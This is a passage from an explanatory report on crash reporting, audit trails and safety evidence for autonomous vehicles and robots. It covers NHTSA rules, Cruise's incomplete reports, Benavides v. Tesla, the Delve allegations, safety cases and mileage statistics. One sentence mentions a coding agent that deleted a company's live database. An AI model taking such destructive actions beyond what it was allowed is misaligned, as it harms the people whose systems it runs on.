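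The group also wanted to cut the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, as in the UN's rules for driver assistance. That would remove the collision with the cyclist from the regulator's data. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car is in control. A shorter window would also make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. The agency offered no evidence that 30 seconds is the right length and asked for research on it.

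NHTSA and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation also disagree about the workload. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, at two hours each, and estimates a total of 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The Alliance says this leaves out crashes that companies must examine but turn out not to have to report. Under a separate programme, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022.

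The carmakers seem to be right about the gap. NHTSA's estimate includes time for reports, updates, training and new accounts, but not for sorting through other crashes. If companies spent 15 minutes on each of 18,000 cases, that would add 4,500 hours, increasing the estimate by nearly a quarter. NHTSA answered that its figures are industry averages and that companies are getting more practised, but neither point addresses the omission.

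Other commenters wanted more reporting, and some proposed that companies also report near misses and collisions that the automation prevented. NHTSA refused because this would increase the reporting burden, and the agency had just narrowed the order to the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations.

Requiring reports only of crashes is a defensible choice for an agency looking for defects with limited staff. But the agency may not learn of a fault that has caused fifty close calls until someone is hit. NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash if it hears of them, for instance from a customer's complaint.

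Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, objected to the definition of notice because a company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may not know it has anything to report. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed them to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to receive the data.

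NHTSA kept the definition and pointed out that notice can come from any source. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company may still not hear about a crash from any source. Under the current rule, a carmaker that installs better crash detection has more crashes to report.

Two commenters asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA said "cryptographic audit ledgers" and real-time third-party checks were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that an extra layer of verification would delay the reports. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates when it sees reason to.

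The last large dispute was over how much companies can keep secret. NHTSA publishes the reports every month but removes personal information, and companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Consumer Reports thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. NHTSA says the law forbids it to release genuine business secrets and that it has limited what companies can claim.

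Several of these arguments will come up again, because the order lasts only until April 2028 and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent rule. In July 2026 the rule was still an item on the transport department's agenda, according to Sidley Austin's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and no proposal seems to have appeared since. According to an earlier agenda, which Sidley Austin covered at the time, the rule might widen the reporting duties.

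Congress could act first. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would replace the order with a national crash repository and bar states from requiring the same reports, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley Austin. Two earlier versions of the bill failed. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a House bill from June that would direct the transport department to formalize the existing reporting.

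### Why the counts are not a league table

Anyone can download the reports, but counting them by company reveals little about which company's cars are safer, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that companies also differ greatly in how many of their own crashes they find out about.

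Here are three invented carmakers with Level 2 systems:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 50 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 30% | 75% |
| Reports | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

B and C file the same number of reports, although C's cars crash twice as often per mile. Dividing reports by miles correctly ranks C as the least safe, but the comparison between A and B is still misleading. Their cars are equally safe, yet A's appear three times as dangerous because A knows about nearly all of its crashes.

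Crash detection is less of an obstacle to comparing robotaxi companies, since they run their own fleets and their cars send back detailed data. But a million miles on a motorway still isn't comparable to a million miles in a city centre. A careless count can also include the same crash twice, because companies file updates to earlier reports and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. The data contains an identifier for matching such reports, but it doesn't always work.

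The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, used the order's data to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers, then asked NHTSA to require mileage reports in a standard form. NHTSA declined, saying the order is an early-warning system and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation.

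Collecting mileage is at least feasible. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage for individual vehicles from several manufacturers to study how well driver assistance works. Some figures came from the cars' data links and others from visits to dealers, but the results agreed with earlier studies. The manufacturers were cooperating with the government, so the study doesn't show what a compulsory system would cost.

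The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the data has little value without the number of vehicles or miles driven. It uses this to argue against the current order rather than for adding those figures to the data.

### What Cruise left out

The order assumes that companies report truthfully, but in October 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, didn't. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, reaching 12 km/h (7.7 mph).

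The taxi's data explained much of this. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact to the side of the car. The system was designed to clear the road after a side impact by pulling over. It should have stayed where it was if it had recognised that a person was underneath.

Cruise also had video that showed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the pullover or the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the video, in some cases over a poor internet connection, and didn't mention the dragging aloud. They intended officials to learn about it from the video.

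Cruise had no such excuse for its written reports. Under the version of the order then in force, it had to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update after ten. Both described the collision but left out what the taxi did afterwards. They truthfully conveyed that another driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of a taxi that braked and couldn't stop in time, but they concealed the part of the accident for which Cruise's software was most clearly to blame.

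| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California's motor vehicle department | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California's public utilities commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

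Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it took the driverless taxis off California's streets, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise also had to report its fleet size and mileage, which NHTSA still doesn't request from other companies under its general order.

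Better recording wouldn't have prevented Cruise's omission. The company had the sensor data and the video, and its staff had seen the video. A hash chain would have protected the files from alteration, but Cruise could leave a sentence out of a form without altering them. Officials discovered the omission because they eventually saw the full video.

A company could make the same omission under the current order. The order's form has fields for the car's movement before a crash and for the damage, but what the car did afterwards goes in the narrative. The company writes the narrative and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. An independent reader of the public data might therefore not learn about the dragging or realize that the narrative had left it out.

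A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a standard clip from the car's recorder with every report of an injured pedestrian. The images that Regulation 185 will require cars to store would probably have covered at least the start of the dragging. The company would still write its own account, but an official could compare it with the images on the first day. NHTSA's objection about delay is weaker here because the company would only need to attach a file it already has.

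### Prison terms in the UK

American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against falsifying records. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates specific offences for companies that mislead the government about the safety of self-driving vehicles. The offences apply to the company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives and to licensed operators of vehicles with no responsible driver on board.

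Section 24 makes it an offence for such a company to give false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety information it has a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 25 raises the maximum to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information concerned. Individuals can also be liable, including senior managers who consented to the offence or knowingly ignored it.

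Cruise's omission couldn't have caused the woman's injuries because it came after them, so facts like these would seem to fit section 24. Section 25, the more serious offence, would become relevant if the company hid the dragging, kept its taxis on the road with the same software, and another taxi then dragged somebody else.

The British offences also cover withholding information, so they could apply to a case in which nearly every sentence in the report was true. They are untested because the Act's full system is not yet in operation, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. To rely on it, the company would need records of who watched the video, who drafted the report and who approved it. Prosecutors would want the same records to identify the managers who knew.

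## Using the trail after a failure

After a failure, somebody has to turn thousands of log entries into an account of what happened. People investigating the delivery robot's collision could work in this order:

1. Preserve the data. Suspend automatic deletion, take the robot out of service and copy its storage before anyone switches it on again. Hash the copy and note everyone who handles the original. Ask outsiders for their records on the first day, because a shop may keep its security video for only a week.
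2. Put every record on a common clock, using events that more than one device recorded.
3. Identify the software that was running at the time, including its settings. The imaginary bank described by Ojewale and colleagues also has to find out which customers were using the new version and whether anyone had made an emergency fix.
4. Rebuild the sequence. Merge the records into one timeline, note the source of each entry, and mark gaps instead of filling them with guesses.
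5. Trace the sequence back to development decisions, such as the approval that limited version 4.2 to quiet residential streets.
6. Compare the timeline with the physical evidence and the witnesses' accounts. Interview witnesses before they see any video, since it can change what they remember.

The last step can overturn the findings of the earlier ones. If the robot's wheels locked and it slid on wet pavement, the log would show that it had stopped in time, but the tyre marks would show that it hadn't.

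### How two seconds can reverse the story

Suppose a robotaxi is on a test drive with a safety driver behind the wheel. The driving computer logs the warnings it gives, and a separate camera films the driver. The camera's clock is two seconds slow.

| Event | Driving computer | Camera | Camera, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sounds | 16:20:10.0 | | |
| Driver grabs the wheel | | 16:20:09.2 | 16:20:11.2 |
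| Impact | 16:20:13.0 | 16:20:11.0 | 16:20:13.0 |

The driver reacted 1.2 seconds after the system warned her, but without the correction she appears to have spotted the danger 0.8 seconds before the warning. Investigators can find the error because both devices recorded the impact, at times two seconds apart. They should add the correction in a separate column and leave the original times unchanged.

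Clocks also drift, so it helps to compare a second shared event, such as the start of the trip. If investigators can match the two clocks only to within 0.3 seconds, they can still be confident about the order of two events 1.2 seconds apart, but they should report the order as unknown if the events are 0.2 seconds apart.

UN Regulation 157 allows errors of this size. Its tolerance is one second, so the recorders of two cars in the same collision could differ by two seconds and both comply.

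### Rehearsing an investigation

A company can test its trail without waiting for an accident by choosing a past event at random and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct it from the records alone. Most of the events chosen should be ordinary ones, such as a hard stop or a refused refund, because staff may already have tidied up the records of known incidents.

The outsider gets a time, a place and a list of questions: which version was running, who approved it, what the system detected, what it did, and whether a person intervened. The outsider can request records through the normal channels but can't ask the developers what happened. If possible, the company should hold back one independent source, such as video from a street camera, to check the answers afterwards.

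The trail fails the rehearsal if any of these things happen:

- The outsider can't identify the version, the settings or the person who approved them.
- A developer has to explain what an entry means.
- A search finds nothing, and nobody can show whether the record never existed or the search missed it.
- Two records conflict on a point that matters, and nothing else can settle it.
- The work takes longer than the shortest reporting deadline the company faces.
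- The finished timeline contradicts the evidence that the company held back.

The last failure is the worst, because the company would have sent a regulator a confident but false account. The outsider doesn't have to explain why a neural network mistook a child for a bin, provided the records contain what engineers need to replay the decision.

One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that a company can reconstruct events from its audit trail. If the company fails to reconstruct one event in ten, a single rehearsal has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a year of monthly rehearsals has a 72% chance.

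### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h (62 mph), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, which still required him to watch the road. The dispute over records that followed could also arise with a driverless car.

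Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and wanted the "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can use it to make a video of what the car detected and planned. The best account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

| Date | Event |
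|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs start asking for the crash data and the video |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court it has no log data beyond what it has handed over |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers; the plaintiffs' experts then recover the whole snapshot and find that the car had sent it to Tesla |
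| April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the costs of the dispute |

Tesla accepts that it had the data all along. It says it searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat the defect as proved.

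Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she wasn't persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. She also noted that, three months before the trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the car's own copy of the snapshot was nearly lost. After Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receiving the snapshot, the car marked its copy for deletion, as it normally would. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

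In 2024, Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held. An expert witness for the plaintiffs warned that this could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that would run in the same storage as the snapshot. A hacker working for the plaintiffs used a copy of the storage instead and found the key data within minutes.

According to the same report, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. The public accounts don't fully reconcile this testimony with the finding that Tesla had the data throughout. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but said it would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

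In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.5 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla (2025) then asked for a new trial, partly because of the data dispute. It argued that its handling of a file after the crash couldn't show that the car was defective beforehand. By its account, the judge ruled during the trial that the dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs tell the jury that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla is right that a failed search in 2023 couldn't change how the car behaved in 2019. The verdict doesn't show how much the dispute affected the award, though one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought it explained the punitive damages.

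Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and three other business groups filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

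The recorder and the link to Tesla's servers both worked that night. The search failed, and Tesla took the empty result as proof that no file existed. If a rehearsal in 2020 had happened to pick this crash, it might have exposed the problem, because the outsider would have had to establish whether the snapshot had ever reached the servers.

### Who can get at the records

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the computers for five years and a hacker could read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data if the same accident happened today. Tighter access also keeps out thieves, so cars shouldn't simply be made easier to break into. A safer arrangement would give the owner and the police a receipt after every crash, with the file's fingerprint and storage identifier, and let accredited investigators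 read the data with a documented tool. The company could help with the extraction but shouldn't be the only party able to do it.

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can't access its audit trail herself, so she needs a court's help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, strengthens the position of people like her. It explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Robots put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which require the injured person to prove the defect and leave access to company documents to national law.

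Under the new directive, someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the directive's preamble, the company may have to compile data it holds into new documents, which could well include a video like the one in the Tesla case. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the company can rebut the presumption.

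In Florida, the plaintiffs had to show bad faith before the court could treat the defect as proved. The directive's presumption depends on the failure to disclose, and its text doesn't require proof that the failure was deliberate. A company with a badly indexed archive could therefore face the presumption even if it had searched honestly. The Tesla plaintiffs might have gained little from the presumption, since they had the data before the trial.

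The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, but keeping less evidence does not necessarily protect the company. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, and according to the preamble this includes lacking a logging function that the law requires. A court can also help a claimant who faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, if a defect is at least likely. Claimants generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, which is another reason to keep logs for longer than six months.

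Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury or for damage to private property or data they don't use for work. So PocketOS, the company whose live database a coding agent deleted, couldn't have used it.

### Independent investigators and shared data

A lawsuit may reveal the facts of one accident only years later, and a settlement may keep them private. Falco and colleagues want trusted, transparent investigation agencies for autonomous systems and a public database of anonymous data on accidents and near misses. Their proposal goes further than the system in American aviation, where companies share incident reports voluntarily and the public sees only approved analysis of the combined data. Sharing is most useful for rare faults. If ten robot companies each see one robot fail to detect a white cane, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but their combined reports could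 show a pattern.

Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its written reports, which is a good reason to have investigators who don't depend on the company's account. Companies cite privacy, trade secrets and liability as reasons not to share data, and each objection has some merit.

An agency could protect privacy and trade secrets by withholding the recordings and publishing only the type of event, the conditions and the findings. However, outside researchers could then check less of its work.

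Liability is the harder objection, because a company that expects its reports to be used against it in court has a reason to define "near miss" as narrowly as it can. According to Tesla, the judge let the jury hear about other accidents listed in an NHTSA report, to show that Tesla knew of them. The plaintiffs argued for punitive damages partly on the ground that Tesla itself had reported dozens of similar accidents.

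The same judge excluded the opinions and probable-cause findings of the National Transportation Safety Board. Lawmakers could extend that protection to near-miss reports that companies share for safety research, while still letting courts order the release of the original logs. Victims would lose an easy way to prove that a company had been warned, so the protection shouldn't cover crashes in which someone was hurt.

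### What came first and what caused it

Even a complete and accurate timeline doesn't explain why a failure happened. Suppose a company installs new software on some of its robots on a Monday, and they have three collisions that week. The update came before the collisions, but so did a cold spell that iced the pavements. The company can use its trail to compare robots. If those with the update had three collisions in 900 trips and the others had ten in 3,000, both groups had one per 300 trips, and the ice looks like the better explanation. Three collisions are too few to rule out the update as a cause.

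A single accident offers no such comparison, so investigators have to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. They can sometimes test this by simulation, as Volvo did after the Uber crash in Tempe, but testing is much harder when the answer depends on what a person would have done.

The jury in the Tesla case watched a video made from the recovered snapshot. The car detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and then a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead, and it planned a path straight through the parked SUV. At 100 km/h, it would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said that separate radar data showed the car detecting the SUV from more than 107 metres away, almost four seconds before impact. Tesla's records showed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and that the car had warned him that pressing it would stop the cruise control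 from braking.

Both sides used the same video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both claims can be true, because an accident can have more than one cause.

*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom ruled before the trial that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. No recorder could show whether McGee would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had refused to work on that road. The jurors had to judge that from his testimony, and nobody could have calculated their figure of 33% from the log.

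## What automated compliance evidence can show about safety

Investigators use an audit trail to explain one accident after it happens. A company that wants to deploy robots on the street has to defend the broader claim that its robots are unlikely to hurt anyone next month. All of its automated checks can pass without giving that claim much support, because the same evidence might be used to support four different claims.

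| Claim | Example for the delivery robots | What automated evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| The record is intact | Nobody has altered May's logs | A lot, if an outsider holds the fingerprints |
| The team followed its process | The safety manager approved version 4.2 before anyone installed it | A lot, if the records are complete |
| The process is adequate | The tests would have caught a dangerous fault | Little: it shows that the tests ran, not that they were the right tests |
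| The system is safe | The robots are unlikely to injure anyone | Little: it covers mostly what the team thought to measure |

A record can be intact even if the process it documents was sloppy, and a team can follow a poor process perfectly. A robot could also be safe without any records, but its maker would have trouble convincing anyone that it was.

A program can count the 60,000 winter images for the P31 perception model, but somebody who knows the streets has to decide whether they are enough. That depends on who uses the pavements, what those people look like in the rain, and how much harm a mistake could cause.

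### What automation does well

Automated checks are usually better than manual ones at showing whether a team followed its process, because an auditor working by hand checks only a sample. If ten of a company's 3,000 deployments had no approval, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about an 8% chance of finding any of them. A program can check all 3,000 and find all ten, provided the log lists every deployment.

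Automated evidence is also more current. If someone switches off a robot's recorder the day after a yearly audit, auditors may not discover it for almost a year, while an hourly automated check detects it within the hour.

Reading 3,000 approvals at five minutes each takes 250 hours. A program can check them in seconds, and the work of writing and maintaining its rules hardly depends on the number of deployments, so a small company can check every release. Programs also don't make typing errors. A person who copies 3,000 version numbers into a spreadsheet and gets one in 200 wrong makes 15 errors, any of which could look like a violation or hide one.

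How much automating compliance evidence helps safety depends on how the company uses the hours it saves. It could have its engineers look for hazards nobody has thought of, or employ fewer engineers.

### The allegations against Delve

Even evidence that a team followed its process may be unreliable, depending on how it was collected. Several firms sell software that gathers evidence for SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. One is Delve, a start-up that reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

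On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver published a post accusing Delve of faking compliance. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article for the business magazine Inc., reports that the post alleged Delve had produced fraudulent audit reports and made up evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. In *Delve*, DeepDelver describes the product as a pack of templates with pre-filled forms that customers only had to save, and alleges that Delve drafted conclusions that outside auditors should have reached themselves.

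Delve denied faking evidence. It said customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms, and that it offered templates, as its competitors did. "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'", the company said, according to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*.

The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. That seriously hurt the company, but it isn't a finding of fraud, and nobody has proved the accusations in the news reports.

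The dispute exposes a weakness that any such product could have. A template for board minutes is a harmless way to save time if the board meets and edits the text, but it produces false evidence if the board never met. Either way, the file has a title, a date and a signature, so a program that checks for signed minutes will pass it.

Auditors should therefore treat evidence that software reads directly from a system differently from evidence that people type in. A cloud provider's record that a company's storage is encrypted is hard to fake with a template. An auditor could check board minutes by interviewing a director or by looking for a recorded decision that later changed something. A platform that serves hundreds of companies could also search for identical minutes. Timestamps would help test the allegation about auditors, since an honest auditor's conclusion should not predate the evidence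 for it.

Even a flawless SOC 2 report would not show whether a robot's brakes work. A company that cites compliance evidence to claim its robot is safe needs an argument for why the evidence supports that claim.

### The safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks that claim into narrower ones, explains why these are enough to support it, and backs each one with evidence such as a test result. Reviewers can then challenge the reasoning as well as the evidence.

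The UN's new rules for driverless cars use safety cases for this reason. They include Regulation 185 and a companion global technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft of the companion requires a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer must support this with claims, arguments and evidence, show that its test methods are credible, and have its safety management system audited. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, the tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads.

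Here is a small safety case for the delivery robots, with a result beside each piece of evidence that a program can check. The figures are invented.

```
CLAIM: Version 4.2 is acceptably safe on Northside's pavements
|
+- ARGUMENT: We listed the ways a robot could hurt someone,
   and we control each of them
   |
   +- CLAIM: Robots detect pedestrians
   |    EVIDENCE: missed 0.3% in tests (limit 0.5%)       PASS
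   |
   +- CLAIM: Robots stop in time
   |    EVIDENCE: longest stop 0.6 m (limit 0.8 m)        PASS
   |
   +- CLAIM: Robots stay in their approved area
   |    EVIDENCE: no boundary crossings in 30 days        PASS
   |
   +- CLAIM: Every robot runs the approved version
        EVIDENCE: hourly check of the whole fleet         PASS
```

A robot stops at the bottom of a kerb ramp to wait for a gap in the traffic while a woman in a wheelchair is crossing towards it. She can't get past the robot to the pavement, and she is stuck in the road when the lights change.

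The robot detected her, stood still, stayed inside its area and ran the approved version, so all four results are still PASS. But the claim at the top is false because the team never listed a stationary robot as a hazard. The mistake is in the line that begins "We listed the ways", which has no evidence under it.

The team could add a claim that its list of hazards is good enough, but the evidence would have to come from people. Wheelchair users could try the routes, and staff could read complaints and other companies' accident reports. The team could then show that it had looked in sensible places and that recent searches had found little, but it could never prove the list complete.

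Automation becomes useful again once someone has identified the hazard. The company could count how often a person waits within two metres of a stationary robot for more than five seconds. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for companies to attach such measurements, known as safety performance indicators, to the claims in their safety case and to treat a bad reading as a sign that a claim may be false. If the team had claimed that robots never block a ramp for more than five seconds, one logged blockage of 40 seconds would disprove the claim.

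UL 4600 also contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for companies to consider, which makes it harder to forget one. An assessor checks whether the company has a sound safety argument and has dealt with the topics in the standard. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark for safety, so two companies could satisfy it with quite different evidence.

### Safety cases written by language models

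Language models can draft trees like this one in minutes. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Sivakumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write safety cases for an X-ray system and for a car component that recognises tyre noise. They compared these with human-written cases and judged GPT-4's versions moderately accurate.

However, similarity to a human's version is a weak measure, because a draft of the robot's safety case could match an expert's in every line except the one about the kerb ramp.

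Language models seem more promising for finding flaws in a safety case than for writing one. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. In tests on two systems, the models found defeaters that experts already knew and suggested feasible new ones. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and concluded that it could help a human analyst.

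The models in these studies were far weaker than today's, so current ones probably draft and criticise better. But the studies don't measure how often a model misses an important hazard. A company could estimate this by deleting 20 known hazards from a finished safety case and counting how many the model restores. A model that restores 18 is a good assistant, but this test covers only hazards that somebody had already thought of, and the model may have learned some of them from published accident reports.

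### When a tool needs its own evidence

When engineers rely on a tool to check something instead of checking it themselves, the tool's mistakes carry over into their work. AI auditors, for example, sometimes miss planted flaws or raise false alarms. Aviation and car engineers deal with this through tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a tool is reliable enough for one particular job.

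In aviation, the main documents are DO-178C, on aircraft software, and its supplement DO-330, on tools. A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies the output. The effort depends on what an error in the tool could do. The requirements are strictest for a program that generates flight code, because it could put a fault into the aircraft. A program that checks code can only miss an existing fault, so its requirements are lighter, but they increase if the team also relies on it to justify dropping another precaution.

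Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a tool needs no qualification if a fault in it could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor let one go undetected. Otherwise, whether it needs qualification depends on how likely the team is to prevent or notice the tool's mistakes.

| Confidence that the team would prevent or notice a mistake | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
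|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Not needed |
| Medium | 2 | Needed |
| Low | 3 | Needed, with more demanding methods for the most critical parts |

A team can qualify a tool by testing it against its specification, examining how its maker developed it, or choosing one whose maker followed a safety standard. The team can also cite a history of reliable use, but only if the same version was used for a comparable job.

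The short Python function that looks for deployments without an approval would be easy to qualify because it has an exact rule and the company can run it on invented records whose correct results are obvious. A language model that reads logs for misleading statements would be much harder to qualify. Nobody can list every misleading sentence in advance, the model may give a different answer on a second run, and the provider may replace it next month.

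Both standards suggest a practical way around this, which is to let the model add to the company's checks without replacing any. A mistake by the model then mostly wastes time, since it might flag harmless conversations or propose a silly hazard. But once staff read fewer conversations because the model has cleared the rest, the company is relying on the model and needs evidence that it is reliable enough. Managers may not notice this change, because reviewers can become careless without anyone changing a rule.

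### How many miles are enough

A company might prefer to cite its driving record instead of arguing that its cars are safe. Millions of miles without a death are direct evidence of safety, but evidence about rare events builds up very slowly.

If deaths occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−rn</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a record of no deaths. In that case *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, *n* miles without a death would occur less than one time in 20.

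About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Putting that rate into the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles.

| Miles without a death | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 250 times |
| 10 million | 30 | 25 times |
| 100 million | 3 | 2.5 times |
| 250 million | 1.2 | Equal |

A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, using a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They arrived at 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years.

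A fleet with 10 million clean miles may be much safer than human drivers, but those miles are too few to prove it, so the bound shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate of how dangerous the cars are. The miles must also resemble the driving the company is making a claim about. A clean record on dry motorways in Arizona is poor evidence of how safe the cars would be in Boston in January.

Companies can get results sooner by counting events that are more common than fatal crashes. If human drivers have some type of minor crash once per million miles, three million miles without one are enough to suggest with reasonable confidence that a system does at least as well. But a system that avoids minor crashes might still fail in the unusual situations that kill people. The company's safety case therefore needs to include an argument that minor crashes predict fatal ones, so that reviewers can question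 it.

### Why each update weakens the evidence

The calculation also depends on the system staying the same, but developers change self-driving software every few weeks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a fault in 2025 that illustrates this problem. The company described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA.

Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on, although the law required it to wait. The feature for avoiding obstruction had been in place for some time before the release without causing this fault.

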